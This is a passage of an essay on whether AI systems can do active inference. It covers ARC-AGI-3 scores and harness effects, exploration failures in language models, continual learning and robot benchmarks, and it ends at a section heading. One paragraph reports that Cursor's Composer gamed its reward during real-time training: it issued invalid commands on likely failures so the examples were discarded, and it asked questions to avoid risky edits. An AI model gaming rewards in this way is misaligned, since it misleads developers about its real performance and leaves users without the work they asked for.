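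The formula matches variational free energy, which measures how well a belief fits a signal, not expected free energy, the score that leads an active inference agent to seek information. The formula has no term for information gain. If someone locks both boxes, looking and not looking earn the same reward, so ideal training would leave the model unchanged. It would still look 20% of the time, as it learned to do from human-written text.

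Real training may not reach the ideal result either. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that training approaches a match with Bayesian inference as it converges. It adds that, in practice, an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain some regular patterns in how reward grows during training.

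*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of steps, which is closer to how developers now train agents. When results depend partly on chance, however, Bayes' rule would make every rewarding sequence more probable, including those in which the agent opened a box without looking and happened to find food. The agent can change how often it looks but not its luck, so making the lucky sequences more probable is the same wishful thinking that active inference has to avoid when it treats preferences as beliefs.

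The formula includes no reward for curiosity itself, so how much an agent explores after this kind of training depends on the habits it learned from text and on whether exploring earned reward. Those habits may not carry over to situations unlike anything in the text or the training environments. ARC-AGI-3 tests agents in such situations, using a set of unfamiliar games without instructions.

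## How well AI agents explore unfamiliar environments

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games that come without rules, instructions or a stated goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026 to test whether AI agents can learn how a new environment works by acting in it. The foundation's designers invented the games and kept 110 of them private so that neither people nor models would have seen them before.

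According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player must explore to get the information it needs. It must use what it sees to build a model that predicts the effects of its actions. It must also work out its goal, plan how to reach it, and change the plan when something unexpected happens.

Most of the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests have close counterparts in active inference. Exploring corresponds to seeking information gain, modelling to learning a generative model, and planning to comparing the expected outcomes of different actions. Goal-setting is the exception, because an active inference agent starts with preferences, whereas a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to discover what counts as winning. The player also starts with less knowledge than the simulated agent of Friston and colleagues, which lacked only one rule of its game.

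The games rely on some knowledge that people acquire early in life, such as that objects persist, things fall and some objects pursue goals. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so literacy and cultural knowledge don't help.

### One of the games

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square.

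In the game ls20, the player must carry a symbol to a goal, and the symbol must match a target. Touching one kind of marker rotates the symbol, and touching another changes its colour. The player has limited energy, and each refuelling station works only once. By the fifth of seven levels, the rotation marker is moving, so the player has to time the contact.

Players get no explanation of any of this, so a player who sees an odd shape on the grid can guess what it does but has to touch it to find out. Touching it uses a move and may waste energy, but what the player learns will help on every later level.

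Pressing keys at random wins the first level of the game ls20 about once in 355 attempts. Thirteen members of the public tried the game and six finished it, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

### How the score works

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula for each level that an agent completes:

level score = (human baseline ÷ agent's actions)²

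The human baseline is roughly the median number of actions among first-time players who completed the level. An agent scores 25% for the level if it needs twice as many actions, 1% if it needs ten times as many, and zero if it doesn't complete the level.

Each level's weight is its number, so later levels count more. In the game ls20, the weights add up to 28, so an agent that completed only the first four levels, at human efficiency, would score 10/28, or 36%. The total score is the average over all the games.

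ARC Prize revised two parts of this formula in April 2026. The baseline on each level had been the second-best player, so one person's lucky early choice could set it. ARC Prize replaced that player with the median player. It also raised the maximum score on a level from 100% to 115%, because people who beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one were finishing below 100%. Together the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point. Under the revised formula, an agent can make up for a slightly slow level with faster ones, so it can score 100% in total without matching the baseline on every level, although ARC Prize describes a total of 100% as matching or beating the baseline on every level.

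An average person scores far below 100%. ARC Prize says that humans can solve every game, meaning that at least two people finished each one. Across the 25 public games, its figures show that people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI estimated from the logs of those attempts that the average tester would have scored 48% (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

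The score counts only actions, so thinking for longer doesn't lower it. The human testers had about 20 minutes for each game and earned five dollars for each one they finished, so they had more reason to save time than to save key presses. A model can reason at length before every move. The comparison therefore favours players that use long deliberation to reduce the number of actions they take.

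It also doesn't require agents to keep up with events, because nothing in a game changes until the player acts. The designers chose this format to test reasoning rather than reflexes. An agent could score 100% and still fail at a task like watching a pan on a stove, where delay has consequences.

A perfect score would not show that an agent minimises free energy either. In these games, looking at something useless, such as the arrow above the locked boxes, would use up an action and lose points. The highest scores therefore go to agents that seek only useful information, as an ideal reward maximiser does.

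### From below 1% to 100%

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that frontier AI scored 0.26% on the ARC-AGI-3 games when they were released. The technical report lists four models, and the best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. About a month later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The table shows how quickly this changed. The scores are for 55 private games. Most come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the two for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

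| Model | Month in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), standard harness | September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), provider adapter | September | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | November | 99.09% |
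| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November | 100% |

Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. This figure must come from the run that scored 99.9%, because an agent that efficient would have scored well above 62.7%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists one score per model without naming the harness, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the score with the provider adapter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also used a provider adapter when it scored 100%.

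Not every recent model can do this. In September and October 2026, xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10.05%, a DeepSeek model scored 5.81% and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42%. Any general claim that "current AI" can or can't explore is therefore wrong about some models. But the best systems can now seek out information, at least in environments that change only when they act.

The agents are efficient only in the number of actions they take. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. Human testers were paid around $130 per session, in which they completed about nine games, plus $5 for each game they finished.

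ARC Prize found that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, gives an example from the game s5i5, where the model's notes recorded the level, a hub's orientation and the lengths of various mechanisms in a few characters each. Marcus has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and he called the result vindicating. He added that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was, and he expected many problems in open-ended tasks outside games.

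### What the harness preserves

The gap between Astra's two scores comes from the harness, particularly how it handles the model's memory. People had already been arguing about this for months.

At launch, ARC Prize gave every model the same short instruction, to play the game and win, and no tools, because it wanted to measure the model's general ability rather than the skill of engineers who build aids for a particular test. The *ARC-AGI-3* report supports this policy with results from a Duke University harness. Its developers had worked with three of the public games, and the harness was then tested on others. In one of these, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in another the score was 0% with or without it.

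In July 2026 OpenAI objected that the official harness understated its models' abilities. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol had a record of its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and ideas behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

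OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning, and instead of deleting old material, it used compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote a sixth as much text.

Chollet accepted part of the objection. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use, as long as the settings and cost are published. When Astra came out, ARC Prize tested it with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and with the provider adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning between turns and compacts long histories.

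With the adapter, Astra's score hardly depended on how much it reasoned before each move. At a medium setting it scored 98.4%, compared with 38.6% under the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". At that setting there should be little private reasoning to preserve, which suggests that most of the adapter's benefit came from keeping the history of the game.

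The same article warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol scored under the standard harness, as many reports did. It also describes how OpenAI altered five figures for other tests in its launch announcement after publishing it. The ARC-AGI-3 figure changed from 98.6% in a draft sent to journalists to 99.9% in the published announcement, but ARC Prize had measured both scores at different reasoning settings.

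This raises the question of whether the ability to explore belongs to the model or to the whole system. The provider adapter contains no knowledge of the games. It gives the model access to its own past, which a person playing ls20 already has. A person who forgot every thought after each move and had only a few notes would play badly too. Testing with the adapter is therefore the fairer comparison with people, while the standard harness partly tests how well a model writes notes to itself.

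Memory alone doesn't explain the result, however. Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction, but it scored only 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones on which Astra scored 99.9%. Under the standard harness, the best score by an OpenAI model rose from 7.78% to 62.7% between July and September. Most of the improvement over those two months came from the model, although it needed a working memory to perform this well.

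### A model of the world written as a program

Some harnesses add much more than memory. The Next Web briefly mentions that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness from the chip company Nvidia. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail another harness, whose method resembles active inference.

With Schema, the language model writes down its understanding of a game as a computer program. Given the current state and an action, the program predicts what the player will see next. The harness then supports the model in several ways:

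1. It replays every past action through the program and reports each prediction that doesn't match what happened.
2. It searches inside the program for a sequence of actions that reaches a chosen goal, without using any real moves.
3. It carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as a prediction fails.

The model decides what to investigate, when to revise the program and what to aim for. A goal can be to win the level or to reach a situation that would reveal how something works.

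In ls20, for instance, the program might predict that a key will stay orange when the player crosses a certain square. If the key turns blue instead, the harness cancels the rest of the plan, and the model adds a rule about the colour marker. This loop of prediction, action and error resembles the one active inference describes. However, Schema treats every mismatch alike instead of weighting it by precision, and it has no formula for information gain, so the language model chooses what to investigate.

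Zeng and colleagues tested Schema on the 25 public games. Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Claude Code, an ordinary programming harness that lets the model keep notes and run code. The same model scored 99.2% in Schema, finishing all 183 levels with 57% as many actions as the human baseline.

A large harness makes it hard to know what is responsible for such a gain. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, raises this problem about an earlier agent that combined several similar features. Zeng and colleagues addressed it by taking parts away. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games that take people the most actions:

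| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Without checks against past events | 62.3% |
| Without search for plans | 59.2% |
| With notes in ordinary prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| Without checks during a plan | 52.4% |

Performance fell most when the agent was allowed to carry on after a failed prediction. On the second level of the game ls20, this version assumed that refuelling stations work more than once. It took another 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of its actions came after a wrong prediction that should have stopped its plan.

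Search mattered because an agent can have an accurate model of its world and still use it badly. On the fifth level of ls20, the version without search had a program that correctly predicted all 252 events so far, yet it needed 233 actions to finish the level, while the complete version needed 65.

These results make it harder to tell whether to credit the language model or the whole system than it was with the provider adapter. The language model forms the hypotheses, but ordinary software detects the errors and finds the routes. In a person, one brain does all of this. The combined system tests and corrects its predictions by acting, so it is a counterexample to the view that AI systems can't do this. It doesn't show that a language model would do so reliably by itself.

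The scores may also overstate how well agents explore unfamiliar games. Anyone building a harness can study the public games, so ARC Prize rejects results on them as a measure of progress. According to ARC Prize, one prize-winning entrant in its 2026 competition found that results on the public games were a poor guide to performance on the private ones, and the entry's best run had all its extra machinery switched off. Developers might also have trained their models on thousands of similar games. According to the technical report, ARC Prize believes this kind of training happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests. In one case, a Google model correctly used those tests' colour code without being told it.

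Results on other games reduce these doubts. DiG-bench, from August 2026, consists of text games with hidden rules. In one game, the player can ask whether strings of letters satisfy a secret rule, then has to classify new strings and loses a life for each mistake. Asking good questions first helps the player avoid these mistakes.

Zeng and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public DiG-bench games. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra won 19 games with a basic harness and all 21 with Schema. At a medium setting, it won 11 and lost 96 lives with the basic harness, but won 19 and lost 34 lives with Schema. The traces show that Schema helped because, when an answer contradicted its current rule, the agent asked further questions to distinguish between the remaining explanations and checked the new rule against everything it had seen. Astra won most of the games even without Schema, which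 is good evidence that its ability to explore isn't confined to ARC-AGI-3.

The third test, MazeBench, was much longer. It is set in a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms containing 100 gems, with lifts, bridges, springs and sheets of ice. In 36 hours, Astra with Schema collected 33 gems and visited 139 rooms. The 50 best human players collected a median of 29 gems and visited a median of about 137 rooms, but took more than twice as many actions on average. After 20,673 actions, Astra with Schema had 30 gems, compared with 23 for the same model in OpenAI's Codex harness.

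The agent also used what it had learned much earlier. After about 2,600 actions, it discovered that a player on ice slides until something stops them. Roughly 25,000 actions later, when the harness had summarised the agent's history at least 20 times, the agent entered a new ice maze and planned a 38-step route to the gem. Every step went as the program predicted. The network's weights had not changed, so the knowledge was preserved in the program.

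Zeng and colleagues list several similar systems from the same summer. One of them, OPINE-World, chooses what to explore in a way that is closer to active inference. It prioritizes situations that its current set of object types explains badly, so its own errors guide its exploration. In Schema, the language model chooses what to explore.

### Stopping the search too soon

Language models have also done badly at exploring, even on tasks much simpler than these games. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, gave ten versions of models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba three tasks and a fixed number of queries. Each task contained a trap, a fairly good answer that was easy to find early.

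In HillSearch, the model had to find the highest point of a hidden curve. It could ask for the height at any position between 0 and 10. The curve had seven low hills and one narrow peak at least four times as high. In TreeSearch, the model moved through a branching structure of 772 points. Some branches offered good rewards at first and then levelled off, while others started badly and kept improving. In MaxSatSearch, the model set 15 switches to satisfy as many of 120 hidden conditions as possible. Eighty of the conditions were copies of a single condition on four of the switches, and the other 40 gave no information about how to set those four.

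The researchers compared the models with rules that take a few lines of code. The rule for HillSearch spreads 80% of its queries across the whole range, then uses the rest near the best point found. The table gives GPT-5's average result with 48 queries, as a share of the best possible result. The last two columns show the results when the researchers divided the same 48 queries between separate runs and kept the best answer.

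| Task | Simple rule | GPT-5, one run | Two runs of 24 | Four runs of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HillSearch | 97% | 72% | 83% | 75% |
| TreeSearch | 96% | 63% | 74% | 94% |
| MaxSatSearch | 84% | 78% | 82% | 76% |

The simple rules beat every model on every task. In the failed runs that the researchers examined, a small Qwen model had committed too early. It queried points close to a low hill, followed its first branch to the end, or changed only a few switches at a time. More queries helped the models much less than they helped the simple rules.

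The benefit of separate runs supports this explanation. An ideal strategy would gain nothing from splitting its queries across several shorter runs, because a single run could make them all. But a model can gain, because each new run starts without the earlier run's commitment. For GPT-5, two runs beat one on all three tasks, but four runs gave a large improvement only on TreeSearch.

Six summaries, given at regular intervals, also raised the Qwen model's result on HillSearch from 33% to 62%. They listed the parts of the range the model hadn't tried and included a question about whether it might be stuck near a low hill. The software therefore did some of the exploring, as it does in Schema.

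The study is a weak guide to the best current models. It tested GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, a year before Astra. Even GPT-5.5 could barely play ARC-AGI-3. The researchers also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, though more reasoning might not have helped, since GPT-5 mini scored 58% on HillSearch at a medium setting and 77% at a minimal one.

ARC-AGI-3 tests for this weakness only in part, so Astra's success doesn't prove that it has gone. A level ends when the player wins, so an agent that has settled on a wrong idea stays stuck and has a clear reason to reconsider. In HillSearch, a model that has found a low hill already has a fairly good answer, and its next reading gives no sign that there is a much higher peak elsewhere. Running the three tasks on Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, with their memory intact, would show whether newer models keep looking when they could stop.

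## Learning that lasts and contact with the physical world

ARC-AGI-3 players can forget each game once it ends, and the game doesn't change while they think, but an animal has to remember what it learns, sometimes for years, and decide what to do while its surroundings keep changing. The best AI agents can now carry lessons from one attempt to the next about as well as good human players, at least over five or ten attempts. Storing those lessons in a model's weights is harder, and robots that run on general-purpose AI still fail at most everyday tasks in unfamiliar places.

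### Three places to keep a lesson

Suppose an AI agent that helps in a kitchen burns a cake and works out that the oven runs hot. It could keep this lesson in its context, the text the model can see while it works. That needs no training and preserves every detail, but the context has a limited size and usually disappears when the session ends. The agent could also write a note in a file. The note lasts, but it contains only what the agent chose to record, and it helps only if the agent reads it again. Or developers could train the model on what happened, which changes its weights. The model would then need no note, but the training might damage other things it knows, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

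A person's brain changes as they use it. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, mentions the theory of complementary learning systems, in which the brain learns quickly during an experience and consolidates the result later, offline. An AI agent that takes notes and is occasionally retrained has a rough equivalent of both stages. But in a person they belong to one system, and no engineer has to decide which experiences to consolidate.

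*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares several ways of storing lessons, mostly using one small model, Qwen3-8B. The model learned to use tools, then to answer financial questions, and then biology questions. One method left the weights unchanged and kept rewriting the model's instructions. It improved the financial answers by almost 40% during that stage, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Only one method finished at or above its starting level on all three tasks. It changed the weights but used the previous version of the model as a teacher, which kept the new version close to the old one.

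The same caution was a drawback when facts changed. The researchers trained the model on facts that differed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, and also tested it on facts that had stayed the same. Under the teacher method, its score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect. Rewriting the instructions was the best way to pick up the new facts, though it also did some damage to the old ones. The best place to store a lesson in this model therefore depended on the kind of lesson, though larger models might behave differently.

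### Learning a game over several attempts

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much agents improve when they play an unfamiliar game several times. Its 20 text games have hidden rules, some of which contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and working hard does not. In another, Poisoner, the player serves dishes to a king and has to infer his tastes from what he accepts.

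Players know their goal and the available actions, but not the rules. They play the five hardest games ten times each and the others five times, and get a score at the end of each episode. Ten of the games are identical every time, while the other ten change the characters, objects or layout but keep the underlying rule. The models' weights never change, so an agent can improve only by using its context or notes.

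Between 21 and 30 college students also played each game. They could not use AI or write code, and the researchers paid them a bonus for the highest scores.

Results are percentages of the best possible score, or of an estimate of it, and the hardest games count three times as much as the others. "Best" is a player's highest score in any episode. "Average" is the mean score across all episodes. "Gain" is the change in score from the first two or three episodes to the last two or three, and "slope" is the average rise per episode. OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex are harnesses.

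| Player | Best | Gain | Slope | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | +21.6 | +7.33 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 81.8 | +27.1 | +6.59 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, OpenCode | 80.1 | +23.0 | +5.22 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenCode | 76.2 | +23.8 | +5.88 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 74.5 | +21.3 | +5.13 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 74.3 | +22.2 | +5.66 | 54.8 |
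| Qwen 3.8 Max, OpenCode | 72.5 | +25.2 | +6.30 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenCode | 57.0 | +14.5 | +3.71 | 41.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, no memory between episodes | 53.4 | −5.1 | −1.08 | 36.6 |
| Average student | 43.6 | +10.4 | +2.72 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini, OpenCode | 34.0 | +9.2 | +1.83 | 22.3 |

Claude Opus 5 did not improve when it started each episode without memory of earlier ones, so the other agents' gains came from experience, not from luck or warming up. Scores also depended heavily on the harness, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 Sol's best score was 17 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than in OpenCode. Li and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra only in OpenCode, so its score may understate what it can do.

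They emphasise that the top human players outscored every agent. But the top human row uses a different student for each game, chosen afterwards from at least 21, whereas each agent's result is an average of three attempts. Choosing the best of 21 attempts would raise an agent's score too. The average student did worse than 30 of the 31 combinations of model and method tested. These results don't support the idea that people in general learn unfamiliar rules from experience better than current agents do.

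### How people and agents played

People may still explore differently from agents. In the games that stay the same, Li and colleagues measured how similar each episode's sequence of actions was to the previous one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarity averaged 0.54 for people and 0.66 for agents, so people varied their actions more. After a drop in score, people beat all their earlier scores on the next attempt in 33% of cases, and agents did so in 22%.

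This comparison is weaker than it looks. The people were the three highest scorers in each game, and choosing players by their peak scores favours those who set a new best after a bad episode. The agents were six versions of Claude Opus 5, including one with no memory, which cannot tell when it is repeating itself. The comparison left out the Claude Code and OpenCode versions, which scored higher. The 33% is also only 13 of 39 cases, so the difference from 22% could be chance.

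The game records are more informative. In GemForge, players combine ingredients to make increasingly valuable gems. One agent, which rewrites its instructions after every episode, combined jade with opal and got worthless slag. Its new instructions ruled out every combination of that kind, including ones it hadn't tried. It scored 83 in each of its last three episodes, although a score of 791 is possible. This resembles GPT-5's tendency to settle on a local optimum, except that this agent had written its mistake into its instructions as a rule.

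An agent that keeps a full record can later notice that it tried only one combination. With Kimi K3, supplying the complete record of earlier episodes produced a higher best score than any of four methods that condense experience into lessons or instructions. But with Claude Opus 5, two of those methods beat the complete record.

The best students outscored Claude Opus 5.5 in GemForge and Grapevine, where success depended on finding a new strategy. The model did better in RedEye, which requires many rescue steps in the right order, and in Model Auditor, where players must work out the hidden rules of a machine. Successful agents in Model Auditor wrote programs to find the rules, which the students weren't allowed to do. Patience may also have mattered. One of the two best students ran 40 tests on the machine in the first episode, 17 in each of the next two, one in the fourth and none in the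 fifth.

Games that change between episodes test whether a player has learned the rule or only what worked last time. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 points per episode when a game stayed the same, but by only 2.23 when it changed. The difference was much smaller for Claude Opus 5, at 4.10 against 3.51. In SynergyCorp, a game about pleasing bosses, Opus 5 learned to use the items on a boss's desk to predict which actions the boss would like. It applied this to bosses it had never met and got the maximum score of 137. Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch and scored 67. Poth and colleagues consider current AI poor at fitting general knowledge to a new case, but the best models can now do it, at least in text.

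### Changing the weights without losing what they hold

None of the agents in these games learned anything permanently. If someone deleted their records and notes, they would be back where they started.

Writing new knowledge into the weights is possible but unreliable. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 20 invented facts, one at a time, then asked it questions about the first 19. A typical fact was that a metal called zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when training had repeated each fact in the same two formats, and 46% when training had used 24 varied examples of each fact. The original model answered 91% correctly when given the fact in its prompt, although the marking was more lenient.

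How well the model remembered a fact depended mainly on how the researchers taught the later ones, and it forgot less when those later lessons were varied. Training on a fact had made the model more likely to produce a statement of it, and the model typically kept 69% of that increase even when it later failed every question about the fact. O'Neill and colleagues describe continual learning as a long-standing gap between language models and humans, but they didn't give people the same test, and people forget things too.

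*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of this forgetting to words that are missing from the new training text. At each step, training slightly lowers the probability of every word that didn't come next, so a word that never appears in the new text is lowered every time. These reductions are tiny, but the standard training algorithm rescales them until they are as large as any other change. Correcting this removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in models with up to 12 billion weights, without retraining on old text.

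Other results are mixed. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports that after four updates in a row, a model kept only 31% of its recall on the first task. *Experience-Driven Online Learning for Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026) describes an agent that recommends music and learns from its own recommendations. After six rounds of training, it failed on only about 4% of the cases it had originally got right, hardly more than after one round, but recommending music is a single, narrow task. Repeated updates can also cause plasticity loss, where a network becomes worse at learning anything new. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue that plasticity loss and forgetting have the same source, because each update changes the effect of later ones.

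Despite these problems, Cursor has extended the method behind its autocomplete model to Composer, the model that runs its full coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts the users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then checks the new version for signs that it has got worse, and releases it if it finds none. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can update the model several times a day. In Cursor's own comparison, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

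The model also found ways to earn reward without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and corrected the rewards.

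Composer learns from the pooled reactions of many users, whereas a person learns from their own experience. Kongsilp came closer to the human case by having a small model work for one simulated user by day and train each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. He ran 127 of these "lives", some lasting a simulated year. Models that judged their own work improved at first and then got worse. In another version, a separate program judged each attempt from the user's reaction. It misclassified polite remarks about failed purchases as approval, and three of the five models that learned from it collapsed.

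A more careful judge, which first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, kept four out of five models close to the best achievable result for two weeks. By day 60 they had declined to the level of the models that judged themselves. Their lessons were still accurate, but there were too few of them. On a customer service test, 80% of the lessons were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent, because the customer couldn't see whether the job had been done. These models are tiny and far weaker than Composer, but a better model would face the same difficulty, since a user's thanks contain no information that the user doesn't have.

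### Robots in unfamiliar homes and workplaces

Most robots that follow spoken or written instructions now run on vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. A general-purpose model such as GPT-6 Astra can also control a robot through software, without special training.

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds in *RoboColosseum*. Over 41 days in September and October 2026, paid operators tested eight systems at 124 real sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. At each site, an operator made up a task using whatever was there, and two systems attempted it one after the other. The operator did not know which systems they were, which mattered because the researchers include a developer of MolmoAct2, one of the specialised models. The researchers collected 5,699 of these comparisons.

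No system succeeded in more than 13% of its attempts in any of six categories, which ranged from picking things up to folding cloth and using tools. The systems succeeded 30.7% of the time on tasks that operators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% of the time on tasks rated 9 or 10.

The general-purpose models did about as well as the specialised ones. In 901 direct comparisons, the general-purpose model made more progress in 394, the specialised model made more in 265, and the rest were ties. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both made over ten percentage points more progress than their specialised opponents, while Grok 4.7 made less. So knowledge from text and images helps a machine act in the physical world, but not enough to make it reliable. *RobotWorld* (2026) found much the same with 84 robot tasks, of which the best general-purpose model completed 16 and all the models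 together completed 21.

Robots do far better after training in the place where they are tested. Nguyen and colleagues also gave the five specialised models 100 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks, recorded at the test site with the same robot. The best model succeeded in 82% of attempts on a cheap single arm, 84% on a research arm and 94% on a pair of arms. Success in one task was a poor guide to success in another, even on the same robot. One model opened a drawer in every attempt but never put a marker in its holder, while another never opened the drawer but put the marker away in 88% of attempts.

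No model completed any of the five tasks on a walking humanoid. People had performed the same tasks with the robot by remote control, so the models lacked the ability to control its body, not a capable body. The missing part can be small. One model got a laptop lid almost closed in 24 of 25 attempts but fully closed it in only seven.

These skills came from movements people chose, so the training was passive by Pezzulo and colleagues' 2026 definition. Robots can also learn from their own actions. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes robots that practised four fast tasks for up to ten minutes each, including balancing a ball on a plate and picking a block off a turntable. On one task, the new method succeeded in 28 of 30 attempts, and no earlier method succeeded in more than 23. Ten minutes is a short practice time even for a person, but the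 robots started with models that already had a lot of training.

### Acting while the world moves

A robot that takes too long to respond may reach for a cup that is no longer there. Vision-language-action models usually generate a series of movements, called a chunk, and carry out much of it before using new camera images. If an object moves in the meantime, the rest of the chunk is out of date.

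*REACT* (2026) measures this delay with a game in which a robot arm clicks a mouse when a light on a screen turns green. The robot took 1,505 milliseconds on average with a standard setup and 734 with a method that keeps revising the plan as new images arrive. A person operating the arm by remote control took 705. Someone clicking the mouse with their own hand usually needs only about 250 milliseconds. The method also raised the success rate from 3% to 63% on a continuous task, pouring rice into a container and stopping at the right moment.

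A faster model would remove only part of the delay. For one robot in *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026), capturing and transferring the camera image took about 50 milliseconds, the model's calculation 62, and the motors' response 15. These total less than 130 milliseconds, so most of the 1,505 milliseconds in the mouse game came from carrying out an old plan. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from experiments in simulation and on real robots. On a conveyor belt task, changing how much of each plan the robot carried out before replanning helped as much as training the model further. A robot's reaction speed therefore depends partly on the system around the model, just as an agent's ability to explore depends partly on its harness.

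Robots are also getting better at recovering from disturbances. *Catch Me If You Can* (2026) adds a small, fast correction step that adjusts each movement using the latest image while the large model is still working on the next plan. This lets a robot follow a can that starts rolling because the table is uneven or the robot has knocked it. Average success across a mix of tasks with still and moving objects rose from 53.3% to 73%. The correction step's role is somewhat like that of reflexes in active inference.

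But these experiments tested reaction and recovery only in a few prepared tasks, and nobody has good figures for how well robots react and recover in unfamiliar homes. In RoboColosseum's open test, each system tried a task only once, so the results show how widely a robot's skills extend but not how often it would succeed at the same job. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that an earlier test of this kind ranked robots against one another, which doesn't give the probability of success that someone would need before putting one to work. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) add in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* that a robot's methods for stopping or recovering can themselves become unsafe in conditions its developers didn't foresee.

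The least studied ability is learning a skill by handling things and retaining it months later, as a cook does. Learn2Play Bench follows agents for at most ten episodes, Kongsilp's year-long runs took place in a simulated shop, and the robots that practised on their own did so for minutes. A fair comparison with people would require keeping one robot in one home for several months, moving the furniture from time to time, and measuring what the robot learned and forgot.

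## Whether active inference is beyond machines

The failures of today's robots don't show that machines will always lack active inference, because a later design might have it. The third premise, that machines lack it because they are machines, needs stronger support. Either the theory has to exclude machines, or engineers must have tried to build active inference into them and failed for reasons that no better design could remove.

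The free energy principle concerns anything that persists apart from its surroundings, though its developers have often presented it as an account of living things, which might suggest that it excludes machines. Whether it does depends largely on what counts as being apart.

### Markov blankets

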